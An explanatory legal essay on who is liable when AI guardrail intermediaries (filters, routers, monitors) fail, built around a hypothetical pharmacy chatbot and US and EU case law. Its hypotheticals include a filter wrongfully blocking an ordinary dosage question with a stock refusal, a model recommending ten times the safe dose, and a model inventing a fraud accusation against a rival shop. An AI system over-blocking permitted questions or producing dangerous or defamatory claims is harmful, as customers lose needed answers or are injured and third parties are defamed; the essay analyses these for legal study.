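# Who is responsible for AI guardrails: liability of the filters, routers and monitors between AI models and users

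## The layers between an AI model and its user

An AI guardrail is software outside a model that checks, blocks, changes or reports the model's inputs or outputs. Its operator is sometimes the model provider, which trains the model and offers access to it, and sometimes the deployer, which builds the model into a service for users. Often, though, the software belongs to a separate firm, called a guardrail intermediary, that handles messages between the two. An intermediary may sell filtering, routing, monitoring or a mix of these.

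These firms can let a harmful message through or block a harmless one, and either mistake can hurt people. The law has not settled what the firms then owe, or to whom, and no body of court decisions about guardrail intermediaries seems to exist yet. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats California's suit against OpenAI as a current test of how far existing law, made with humans in mind, can cover what a company's models and agents do, but OpenAI is a model provider, not an intermediary. For intermediaries, lawyers mostly have to argue by analogy from rules made for telephone networks, websites, safety inspectors and parts manufacturers.

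### One question on its way to the model and back

Suppose an online pharmacy has a chatbot on its website but didn't train the model behind it. The pharmacy sends customers' questions through a router, a service that chooses which model or host will answer each request, and has configured it to keep costs low. A filter vendor scores every question and answer for harm. A monitoring vendor reviews the logs and raises alerts, without blocking or delaying any messages. A customer looking at a box of painkillers types, "How many of these can I take in a day?"

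Before sending the question on, the pharmacy's own program adds standing instructions to the model, the earlier part of the conversation and perhaps a passage looked up in the drug's leaflet. Checks can run at several points from here on. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a manual page for its NeMo Guardrails library, lists checks on the user's input, retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, calls to outside tools and the model's output. Input and output checks are the most common, and the pharmacy uses only those.

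The first layer is the filter, which receives the text the pharmacy passes to it and returns a score or a verdict. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a light version that returns only a number between 0 and 1 for each safety check, so the pharmacy's own code has to decide whether to block the message, show a warning or call in a human. Cloudflare's *Guardrails* describes a heavier version, a proxy between the application and the model provider that intercepts both prompts and answers. According to Cloudflare, the customer sets each hazard category to flag, ignore or block, and the category codes appear in the customer's logs.

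*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system in production use, shows how little information such a filter works with. The filter outputs a single token, allow or block. Because it runs on every request and every response, its designers want 90 percent of calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. About 93 percent of the text it processes is a fixed preamble of instructions and policy. The system also rejects any prompt that exceeds its length limit, regardless of content, which affects 2.1 percent of traffic.

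A filter outside the model has access only to inputs and outputs, as *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out, so it can't inspect how the model arrived at a number. It also can't see the web page in front of the customer, so "these" in the painkiller question could refer to anything unless the pharmacy sends the product name along. But adding context can cause errors too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested filters with retrieved documents added to the message and found that the extra text sometimes reversed the verdict, usually in the dangerous direction.

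The question passes and reaches the router. OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to many models through one connection, documents the steps of its automatic router. The router first narrows the pool to models the customer's settings allow. A fast decision model then rates eleven aspects of the request, including the kind of task, its difficulty and whether a bigger model would help. The router weighs those ratings against prices and benchmark results to pick a model, giving priority to lower cost on the "low" setting. Choosing the company that will host the model is a separate step, and each host has its own rules on keeping data. The router processes the whole question but rates it for difficulty and cost, and the published steps don't include checking whether a mistake would be dangerous.

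Routers can also change or block a message. If a customer sets up text patterns, OpenRouter will replace matching passages with a placeholder or reject the request before it reaches the model. By default, OpenRouter stores data about each request, such as its length and delay, but keeps prompts and answers only if the customer opts in or an exception applies. One exception is suspected child sexual abuse material, which the company screens for in transit. Another covers certain endpoints where OpenRouter or the host may keep any text to prevent abuse.

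The filter also checks the model's answer before the customer reads it. This second check can't begin until the model has finished. *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn, depending on the filter model. It also describes work on shrinking one such model from 7 billion parameters to 67 million, with some loss of safety, so vendors that offer faster filtering are to some degree offering less protection.

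The monitor is the last layer. OpenRouter can send an outside platform a copy of each exchange, including the messages, the answer, the model's name, the cost and the timing. If the pharmacy switches on Privacy Mode, OpenRouter leaves out the messages and the answer. Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring, also leaves customers to control what it receives. A monitor may therefore hold the fullest record of anyone in the chain or almost none, depending on a setting that somebody else controls. Datadog advertises automated evaluation of traffic for unsafe outputs and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A monitor doesn't change the message, and OpenRouter sends its copy only after the model has produced the answer, so an alert will usually help later customers rather than the one who triggered it.

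### Who runs the guardrail

Different companies can run the same check. Model providers run some themselves. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of its classifiers. Cloud companies that host models add their own checks. Microsoft, by default, filters prompts and answers for harmful content of medium severity or above. A host may also monitor models that another company trained. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of controls that apply while a model is in use, Ansari (2026) reports that Google's cloud has a special tier of abuse monitoring for designated models, including several of Anthropic's.

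A deployer can instead install the tools on its own machines, in which case the tools' developers supply the code but never handle a message. NeMo Guardrails is open source, and Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains how to run it on a platform that the customer manages, without an NVIDIA subscription. *guardscope* (2026) lists other building blocks: Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe; LlamaFirewall, which combines several detectors; and Presidio, which finds and removes personal data. Routers can be installed this way too. With LiteLLM's *Auto Router*, the deployer picks the candidate models and can send simple questions to a cheaper one.

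The third arrangement, and the one the pharmacy has chosen, uses a guardrail intermediary. Cloudflare, OpenRouter and Datadog sell such services, and LiteLLM lists many specialist filter vendors that plug into its gateway, including Aim Security and Aporia. The layers are often less separate than the company names suggest. If Cloudflare's filter misses something, three companies were involved, because Meta trained the model it runs on, Llama Guard 3, Cloudflare operated it and Cloudflare's customer decided what to block. AWS sells access to models, but its *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes a service that checks any text without calling one of them, so AWS can be the host in one transaction and an outside filter vendor in the next. Responsibility depends on the role a company played in the particular exchange, and its usual line of business is a poor guide to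 that role.

### Three events at the pharmacy

In event A, the injury, the cheap model answers the painkiller question by recommending ten times the safe dose. The filter gives the answer a low score and passes it. The customer follows the advice and ends up in hospital.

A filter in perfect working order could let the wrong answer through, because the answer is polite and fluent and contains no alarming word. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that a guardrail can treat inaccurate but plausible medical guidance as completely normal. They work for an AI governance company, which gives them a reason to talk down guardrails, but the product manuals support them on this point. Microsoft sorts harmful content into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a misplaced decimal point fits none of these categories.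 NVIDIA lists fact checking among the uses of output checks, and a filter that compared the answer with the leaflet might well have caught the error. In court, it would matter a good deal whether anyone offered the pharmacy such a check and whether the pharmacy declined to pay for it.

Event B is a wrongful block. Another customer asks for the maximum daily dose of the same painkiller, which is an ordinary question for a pharmacy. The filter scores the question as a sign of self-harm and blocks it, so the customer gets a stock refusal. She may then call a pharmacist or guess the dose.

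Event C, the defamation, harms someone who never used the chatbot. A shopper asks where else to buy the tablets, and the chatbot replies with a false claim that a rival shop has committed fraud. The filter lets the reply through. The rival finds out and complains to the filter vendor, which did not write the claim and cannot check it, but now has a letter saying it is false.

Events A and C are misses, harmful messages that a guardrail lets through (engineers call them false negatives). Event B is a wrongful block, or false positive. A filter blocks any message that scores above a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, the overdose answer scored 0.15 and the blocked question scored 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would let the question through, along with any real cry for help that scored 0.7. Lowering it to 0.1 would stop the overdose answer, but probably also most of the pharmacy's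 legitimate traffic. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both takes a better filter. Settings are also hard to compare between vendors. AWS grades how confident its filter is that a text is, say, hateful, whereas Microsoft grades how severe the content is, so "medium" means something different on each scale. Some wrongful blocks are unavoidable if a filter is to stop worse things, and over-blocking means those beyond the number that would minimise total harm.

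### Duty, liability and immunity

A duty is something the law requires of a company, such as taking reasonable care not to injure its customers. Liability is legal responsibility for a harm, which usually means having to pay compensation. An immunity is a rule that defeats a claim that might otherwise succeed. If the filter vendor owes the hospitalised customer no duty of care, her negligence claim fails and the vendor needs no immunity. If the vendor owes her a duty and was careless, a statute may still give it immunity. A legislature can also impose a duty that only a regulator may enforce, in which case the vendor might pay a fine while the customer gets no compensation.

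An injured person can seek compensation through negligence or strict liability. A negligence claim depends on whether the company failed to take the care that a reasonable company would have taken, and whether that failure caused the harm. In event A, the court would ask whether the vendor had ever tested its filter on dosage errors, and what it had told the pharmacy about them. Under strict liability, the company's carefulness is no defence, but in product cases the injured person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The distinction has become pressing in Europe because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes, the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the manufacturers of defective software and components.

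### Why the allocation is contested

The filter vendor in event A could have prevented the injury by blocking the overdose advice. A model produced that advice, and a router had chosen the model based on a cost setting that the pharmacy picked. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while the regulated business that uses the AI stays primarily responsible. Microsoft, which sells both models and guardrails, helped fund the work. The proposal is sensible, but its criteria can point to different companies. In event A, capacity to prevent harm points to the filter vendor, while contribution points to the model provider and arguably the router, since a more expensive model might have given the right dose.

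Knowledge is scattered in the same way. Reed and colleagues observe that developers don't know how others will use their models, users don't know the models' weaknesses, and nobody in the chain has the complete picture. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" for a company's limited view past the firms it has contracts with. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) adds that control is as dispersed as visibility. In the pharmacy's case, the filter vendor may not learn which model answered, and the router may have kept no text. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes the firm that takes the blame from the firm that controls the records needed to defend or review an output. If the customer sues the pharmacy, the filter's score for the overdose answer may exist only on the vendor's servers.

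The hospitalised customer has a contract with the pharmacy but not with the vendors, and the rival shop in event C has no contract with anyone in the chain. A contract ordinarily gives rights only to those who made it, so both would need some other basis for a claim against the filter vendor, such as negligence, product liability or a statute. Legislators have seldom had these companies in mind. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, found that sites such as Hugging Face, where users upload models for others to download, were in a similar position and fell between the laws on online platforms and the laws on AI.

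A filter vendor will also reply that no filter catches everything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows mathematically that perfect enforcement cannot be assured in general, and concludes that because guardrails are bound to be fallible, nobody can discharge their responsibility by pointing to one. That conclusion weakens the pharmacy's defence that it had bought a filter. The fallibility of guardrails also makes it hard to treat every miss as proof that the vendor did something wrong.

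## When a layer carries someone else's content and when it becomes an author

In event C, the filter vendor let through a false accusation that it hadn't written. The law often protects companies in that position. Since 1996 in the United States and 2000 in the European Union, internet providers, web hosts and social media sites have had a defence against many claims over information that other people supply. Without it, they might have had to vet everything their users posted. A guardrail intermediary can use this defence only if it also handles other people's information, and for now lawyers can argue that point only by analogy.

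### Section 230 in the United States

The American rule is in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, better known as Section 230. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". To use this defense against the rival shop's claim, the filter vendor must show that it provides such a service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the accusation came from someone else.

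Guardrail companies fit the definition of an interactive computer service well. It covers any information service, system or "access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a computer server, or enables that access. An access software provider supplies software or tools that do at least one of the following: filter, screen, allow or disallow content; pick, choose, analyse or digest it; transmit, forward, cache, organise or translate it. Congress partly had in mind software that parents could use to restrict what their children saw online. The pharmacy's filter screens content and its monitor analyses it. Its router chooses models rather than content, but it also transmits messages, which is on the list.

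The server requirement could exclude a developer that publishes filter code for the pharmacy to install, because that developer may not have a server. A vendor that runs its filter in the cloud has one that many customers use. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that a maker of anti-malware software met the definition, partly because customers' programs connected to its servers for updates. Vendors whose installed filters connect to their servers in the same way have a decent argument that they meet it too.

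Defamation claims treat the defendant as a publisher, since defamation requires publishing a false statement. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* quotes the influential decision in *Zeran v. America Online*, which barred suits over a publisher's traditional functions, "such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content." Section 230 has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, but it overrides inconsistent state law, and defamation falls under state law.

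The hospitalised customer in event A might get around this requirement. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed how fast a user was moving, which they said had encouraged a fatal high-speed drive. Their complaint was about the design of Snap's own product and didn't depend on what anyone had posted. The customer could likewise argue that the vendor designed its filter badly. The vendor would answer that her real complaint is its failure to stop a message, and that deciding what to stop is a publisher's job.

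The vendor's defence also depends on who provided the information. The statute defines an information content provider as any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing information. One sentence can therefore have several content providers, and the vendor loses its defence if it becomes one of them. Courts apply a material-contribution test. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website helps develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what allegedly makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com required people looking for housing to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them on the answers. The court held that the site had helped develop that part of their profiles. The site kept its immunity for an open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked.

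### Conduits, caches and hosts in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, sorts services into three categories by technical function. It took these categories, with little change, from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026, *When Hosting Becomes Doing*). A mere conduit transmits information. A caching service stores information temporarily to make its onward transmission more efficient. A host stores information provided by a recipient of the service (a user or customer) at that recipient's request.

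Article 4 of the DSA exempts a conduit from liability for what it transmits if it doesn't start the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information. Whether a filter qualifies depends on how the vendor built it. If the filter only returns a score, the vendor isn't a conduit because it transmits nothing to the shopper. The vendor may not need an exemption, because it never published the accusation to the shopper. But the score is the vendor's own product, and intermediary law wouldn't protect the vendor if the score did harm.

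A filter that works as a proxy carries the model's reply, and as long as it does not change the text, its vendor looks much like a conduit. But a conduit must not select the information it transmits, and a filter that blocks some messages because of their meaning is arguably selecting the ones it lets through. Article 7 of the DSA, which deals with voluntary screening, may reduce this problem.

The caching category applies to very little of what these layers do. The closest case is a gateway that stores a recent answer and serves it again to the next customer who asks the same question.

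The monitor fits the role of host most naturally, because it stores the pharmacy's logs at the pharmacy's request. The exemption may not help it much, since it shows the logs only to its own customer. Privacy is probably a larger legal risk, because a monitor may store thousands of questions about people's medicines. In *Russmedia* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a host can't use the exemption to escape its obligations under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as Baneke and colleagues explain.

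Routers fit the categories worst. A router's job is to select who receives the pharmacy's question, and Article 4, read literally, denies protection to a company that selects the receiver. The answer goes back to the pharmacy, which the router didn't select, so the router could be a conduit for the answer even if it isn't one for the question. That might be enough to protect the router in event C, where the answer causes the harm.

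A router like OpenRouter, which doesn't keep prompts or answers by default, probably isn't a host either. When it does keep text to prevent abuse, it does so for its own purposes, but hosting by definition requires storage at a recipient's request.

### *Coyote System* and control by algorithm

Hosting still matters to routers and filters because the leading European judgment on algorithms concerns it. Coyote System runs a driving-assistance service that passes users' reports of roadside police checks to other drivers. France allowed its authorities to prohibit rebroadcasting certain reports for a limited time and in a limited area. Coyote challenged the French decree, arguing among other things that it was protected as a host. The Court of Justice ruled on 16 June 2026, in a judgment that also covered age checks on pornography sites (joined cases C-188/24 and C-190/24).

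To keep its exemption from liability, a host must be neutral, meaning that it neither knows about nor controls what it stores. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) explains that either knowledge or control is enough to lose the exemption. A provider with control loses it even if automatic processing means that nobody at the company ever learns what the information is, and even if the company set the rules in advance and never touched an individual message. Categorising and indexing information is still neutral, but a provider has control once its algorithm determines "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" information is or is not broadcast. A provider with control also loses the protection of the rule that stops governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

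Lexgo's *Online platforms responsible for content selected by algorithms* quotes another condition, that the provider uses the algorithm "in its own interest or that of its service." According to *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, a note by the law firm De Bandt, Coyote's algorithm combined users' reports, dropped those it couldn't confirm and generated traffic information from the rest. The Advocate General, who advises the court, thought this produced a new body of information. The court left the French judges to decide whether Coyote in fact had control.

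Lawyers disagree about how much the judgment changed. FitzGerald (2026), in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg*, argues that, taken at face value, it eviscerates Europe's equivalent of Section 230(c)(1). Matheson, a law firm, reads it more narrowly in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*. The judges cited an earlier decision that YouTube could recommend videos based on a user's preferences and still be a host, and they did not overturn it. Matheson also points out that a company without the exemption isn't automatically liable, because the claimant must still prove a case under ordinary law. The narrower reading seems right that the exemption survives, but "order of priority" describes most social media feeds, so many companies will now have to argue about whether they qualify.

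Taken literally, the test describes a filter better than a router. A filter exists to determine whether information gets through, and Coyote was filtering when it dropped unconfirmed reports. The vendor's best reply is that its customer has control. If the pharmacy picks the hazard categories and sets the threshold, the vendor can say it runs the algorithm in the pharmacy's interest. That reply is much weaker if the vendor sets the threshold itself and hides it from customers. Baneke and colleagues see a similar problem for the largest platforms, which the DSA requires to manage harmful content even though doing so may make them lose their neutrality.

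A router chooses a model before there is any answer to broadcast, so it doesn't obviously determine how existing information spreads. It also matters whether the router serves the customer, as it does when it follows the pharmacy's low-cost setting, or its own operator, as it would if it sent questions to whichever company paid the highest commission. A later German ruling gives this distinction some support. The court named Mastodon and Bluesky as social networks that could keep hosting protection. Hof (2026) writes in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* that the court's reasoning about user control may prove useful, even though the court misdescribed Bluesky's feeds.

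*Coyote System* interprets the hosting exemption, so it doesn't directly cover a router that stores no messages. But the company running that router can't use the hosting exemption either. To be exempt, it would have to qualify as a conduit, and Recital 18 of the DSA, part of the law's explanatory preamble, makes neutrality a condition of all the exemptions. A court could therefore apply the judgment's reasoning about control to conduits too. If the router fits no exempt category, the ordinary law of negligence or defamation applies without any special defence.

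### Is an AI answer somebody else's information?

The analysis so far has assumed that the reply in event C came from someone other than the filter vendor. That would be obvious if a human had written it, but when a model generates the reply, the vendor has to establish that some other person or company is legally responsible for the words, that this source qualifies under the statute, and that the vendor added nothing that made the words unlawful.

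Under Section 230, a content provider must be a person or an entity. Software is presumably neither, so the content provider must be someone other than the model. The obvious candidate is the model provider, which trained the system that composed the sentence. Another is the pharmacy, which wrote the standing instructions, and a few people might even name the shopper who asked the question. The vendor's argument works with any of them, because each is "another" content provider relative to the vendor. It fails if the court decides that nobody created the sentence in the legal sense, because then there is no other content provider.

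This gives the companies in the chain opposite interests. A model provider that wants immunity has to argue that the words came from users or websites, while a filter vendor is better off if the model provider is the author. During the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poems and polemics go beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content and would lack protection. His remark isn't a ruling, and the court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. But if he is right, the model provider loses its immunity, and the filter vendor has a stronger argument that it handled another company's content.

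The European wording differs in requiring that the information come from a recipient of the service. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Bassini and Palumbo object that a chatbot's users provide only the prompt, while the system generates the output. In *Between search and platform* (2026), Lorente and Gardhouse want to bring ChatGPT under the DSA. They agree that its outputs don't meet the definition of hosting, but think users' prompts do.

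Those objections concern the company that runs the chatbot, and they seem to apply differently to the filter vendor. The vendor's customer is the pharmacy, which supplies the reply for checking. Providing information needn't mean writing it, since someone who uploads a pirated film has provided the film. On that reading, the reply is information provided by a recipient of the vendor's service, whoever wrote it. This argument is harder for the router's operator to make, because it gets the reply from its supplier, the company running the model. The operator could argue that such companies are also recipients because they use its service to reach customers. That is plausible, but it stretches the meaning of "recipient".

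A German court has gone some way towards treating Google as the author of its AI summaries. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishing companies. The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes a search for one publisher's name and the German word for a scam. The overview began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps run by unrelated firms. The first article it cited did not mention the publishers.

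The court held that the overviews were Google's own content because they restated the search results in new words under new headings and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. No website had made those claims, so the judges also worried that the affected publishers might have no effective remedy against anyone if Google had to act only on obvious violations after a complaint, as with ordinary search results. Google pointed out that users could check the links, but the court replied that a self-contained answer gives readers little reason to do so.

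The ruling is provisional, and Google has announced an appeal, according to Security Management. The publishers won an order to stop but no damages, and they lost on two of the contested statements. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that the court decided under German national law and observed that the DSA leaves judges free to order a company to end an infringement. The editors' headnotes to the official German text, LG München I (2026), are broader and place AI Overviews outside the DSA's protections altogether. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, another German court took a different approach in a decision on AI answers.

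Google supplied the AI, ran the search service and displayed the text. At the pharmacy, several companies share those roles, so the judgment supports holding a company responsible for AI text but doesn't show which one. The judgment is quite helpful to a filter vendor that passes a reply on unchanged, because the vendor adds no words or claims and the rival can still sue the pharmacy and the model provider. But the judges also stressed that Google could have compared the overview with its sources. A filter that checks answers against documents can do the same, so its vendor would find it harder to argue that this part of the reasoning doesn't apply to it.

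Bassini and Palumbo, by contrast, would give generative AI companies a hosting-style exemption in return for taking on duties to manage risk. Every company in the chain could then tell the rival in event C that it is an intermediary. The Munich judges refused to create that kind of gap.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a status for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service, which could suggest that OpenAI merely passes on what others have written. But the designation doesn't necessarily contradict Munich, because it imposes duties on OpenAI without granting it immunity. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra obligations, such as assessing and reducing the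 risks its service poses to public security or minors. The DSA also doesn't make clear which of the three categories of intermediary service a search engine belongs to. Lorente and Gardhouse argue for hosting, but they acknowledge that scholars haven't agreed.

The designation also leaves the status of much of ChatGPT uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, only part of the chatbot's total. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service," and it is unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated separately. A pharmacy that reaches an OpenAI model through a router isn't offering ChatGPT, so the decision doesn't address the filter, router or monitor in between.

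### Four ways to handle the false accusation

If the filter passes the accusation unchanged, as in event C, the vendor has a strong defence in the United States under Section 230(c)(1). Screening content is on the statutory list, the rival is suing over a publication, and the vendor contributed nothing to the falsehood. The main risk is that a court finds no other content provider behind the model. In Europe, the vendor of a proxy filter can argue that it transmitted the reply without modifying it, but it would have to rebut arguments about selection and control. A vendor whose filter only returned a score can argue that the pharmacy published the reply.

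If the filter blocks the reply, the accusation never reaches the shopper, so the rival has nothing to sue over. The shopper might object to the missing answer, but Section 230(c)(2) provides a separate immunity for such disputes. The vendor should still be careful about what replaces the reply. A stock refusal is harmless, but a notice that the filter removed "information about fraud" at the named shop would be a new statement, and the vendor may well be its author.

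Rewriting is the riskiest of the four for the vendor, but deleting a swear word and leaving the accusation alone adds nothing to the libel. In *Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit said that an editor who deletes "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork has made an innocent message libellous and is responsible for the result. A filter could do this by accident. Suppose the model wrote, "A reviewer accused the shop of fraud, but a court found the accusation false," and the filter cut the second half because it mentioned a court case. The vendor would have contributed materially to the harm. Even a well-meant change from "committed fraud" to "is under investigation for fraud" creates a new factual claim, which may also be false. In Europe, rewriting conflicts with the rule that a conduit mustn't modify information, and the first two Munich grounds, new words and invented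 claims, would both apply.

The router chose the model before the sentence was written. Under the material-contribution test, picking a cheap model probably isn't enough to make the router an author, because price has nothing to do with this shop or with fraud. American appeals courts disagree about algorithms that choose among finished items. The Second Circuit held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) that matching users with content didn't make Facebook its developer, but the Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and fell outside the immunity. The pharmacy's router doesn't recommend text, so even *Anderson* applies poorly to it. *Anderson* would apply better if the router sent the question to three models, ranked their answers and returned the top one. That router would be choosing the accusation over two other replies, which is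 also much closer to the control that made providers lose their exemption in *Coyote System*.

The rival might therefore drop the defamation claim against an ordinary router and sue it for negligence in choosing the model. Section 230(c)(1) would then protect the router only if the court found that the negligence claim still treated it as a publisher. The rival would also have to show that the router owed it a duty of care.

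## Immunity for blocking content

A company whose filter stops a message relies on a different part of Section 230, subsection (c)(2). Congress wrote it after two New York decisions made it legally safer for online services not to moderate their users' posts.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court held that a passive online service wasn't responsible for content it carried for others. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a state trial court held Prodigy responsible for libellous posts on its bulletin boards because it had chosen to exercise editorial control over them. Together, the rulings created what lawyers call the moderator's dilemma. A service that removed nothing was safe, but one that removed some bad posts could be liable for the ones it missed, even if it knew nothing about them.

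The dilemma also affected companies that made filters. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), Representative Chris Cox warned Congress that *Stratton Oakmont* was deterring software companies from offering parents tools to block pornography. In 1995 Congress considered two proposals, one to ban online pornography at the source and another to encourage better filters at the receiving end. It enacted both in 1996, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban a year later.

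### Blocking content and supplying the means to block it

Subsection (c)(2) protects the companies that run interactive computer services, and the people who use them, from being "held liable on account of" two kinds of action. Paragraph (A) covers action taken voluntarily and in good faith to restrict access to material that the provider or user considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Paragraph (B) covers action to give others "the technical means to restrict access" to the same material. (The printed text of (B) refers to the wrong paragraph, which the Ninth Circuit treats as a typing error.)

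Only (A) requires good faith, which depends on motive. A judge may need documents and testimony to decide that question, so a company relying on (A) can't count on ending the case early. Under (B), a vendor seems to have to show only that it supplied a blocking tool and that it or its user considers the blocked material objectionable. The word "voluntarily" also appears only in (A), so a company might have trouble relying on (A) if a statute required it to block the material.

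At the pharmacy, a filter that only returns a score fits (B), because the vendor supplies the means and the pharmacy does the blocking. The pharmacy could claim (A) as a user of the service. A proxy filter stops messages on the vendor's servers, which looks more like (A), but its vendor could also argue for (B) under the leading case on that paragraph.

The Ninth Circuit decided *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* in 2009. Zango offered free videos, games and music to people who installed its software and agreed to see advertisements while they browsed. Kaspersky's security software classified Zango's programs as adware, a type of malicious software. Zango sued for interference with its business, alleging that Kaspersky's software disabled Zango's toolbar and repeatedly showed users warnings, and that the checkbox for turning the warnings off did not work.

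The court held that (B) protected Kaspersky. Zango had argued that Kaspersky, not the user, decided what to block. The judges replied that users had chosen to buy and install the software, and that Kaspersky had made the means of blocking available whether or not users could override a block. A dissatisfied user could uninstall the program and buy a less restrictive one.

The court did not decide whether (B) contains an unwritten requirement of good faith, or whether anything limits what a company may call objectionable, because Zango raised both points too late. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried about both. In a separate opinion, he warned that a vendor could use (B) to block competitors or to block content "at its malicious whim". His example was a web browser that secretly removed search results critical of its maker. Users who don't know about the blocking have no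 reason to switch browsers, so competition can't correct it.

Fisher's concern applies fairly strongly to AI filters. The pharmacy chose its filter and can replace it, but its customers have no such control. A customer who receives a stock refusal may not know that a filter exists, let alone which company runs it.

### When the blocked company is a competitor

*Enigma* tested Fisher's concern. Enigma and Malwarebytes both sell security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. In late 2016, Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that users didn't seem to like. Its software then began quarantining Enigma's two most popular products. Enigma claimed that the new definition was a pretext for taking its customers.

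The trial judge read *Zango* as giving Malwarebytes complete discretion and dismissed the case. The Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. It held that "otherwise objectionable" does not include software that a company objects to for anticompetitive reasons, because Congress had said it wanted to preserve competition and increase users' control. But the majority rejected Enigma's request to limit the phrase to sexual or violent material, and thought spam and adware could also qualify.

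Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented. She wrote that the statute protects a company that blocks whatever it considers objectionable, with no exception for competitors, and that Congress should fix the law if it is too broad. Her reading is closer to the text of (B), which contains no test of motive. The majority's reading fits the statute's stated aims better, but it weakens the main advantage (B) had over (A), because a plaintiff can now avoid dismissal by alleging a bad motive.

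The case then returned to the Ninth Circuit on a different question. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), the majority held that a security company makes a factual claim that a court can test when it calls a rival's program "malicious" or a "threat", but that "potentially unwanted program" is too vague to count. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented, arguing that all these labels express opinions and that the ruling would chill security companies.

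In June 2024 the trial judge let the false-advertising claim go ahead, partly because the labels had appeared during a free trial, beside an "Upgrade Now" button. Eric Goldman, a law professor who had supported Malwarebytes in court, reports the decision and, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, predicts that most security vendors will stop flagging one another's products, even when users would benefit from a warning.

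### What the immunity offers an AI filter vendor

Suppose the customer in event B guesses her dose after the refusal, takes too much and sues the filter vendor for blocking her question. The vendor would cite (B). She could reply that nobody at the vendor or the pharmacy would have found her question objectionable if they had read it, so it wasn't the kind of material the statute describes. The vendor would answer that it supplied a tool for blocking self-harm content, and that the immunity would protect little if every mistake cancelled it.

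The vendor probably has the better argument. In *Zango*, the court protected Kaspersky despite the complaint about a faulty checkbox, and it described (B) as covering "any action" taken to make blocking tools available. But the parties were not arguing about whether the software had misidentified its target by its own standards, which is what happened in event B. The words "restrict access to material" also fit her question awkwardly, because she already had access to the question and lost an answer that the model had not yet written.

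The pharmacy might also sue, because wrongful blocks cost it sales. *Zango* quotes an earlier opinion that lists breach of contract among the claims that (c)(2) can defeat when a service takes down a customer's post. A pharmacy whose contract promised a maximum rate of wrongful blocks would try to avoid that immunity by arguing that it was suing over the promise rather than any particular block.

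A vendor that sells both filters and models has a harder time claiming immunity if it blocks a competitor. Suppose its filter starts flagging many answers from a rival's model, and the pharmacy switches to the vendor's own model as a result. The rival could make almost the same allegations as the plaintiff in *Enigma*. The vendor would be in a better position if it had applied the same threshold to every model, preferably without giving the filter any information about which model wrote the answer. A sudden change in the criteria that mostly affected one rival would look bad, as it did for Malwarebytes.

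A vendor that lost the immunity would be liable only if the rival proved false advertising or some other wrong. The 2023 decision suggests that the vendor's choice of words would matter. It is hard to call a score of 0.7 a false statement, but "unsafe" is closer to "threat", particularly when a dashboard applies it to the rival's model and offers the vendor's own model as a replacement.

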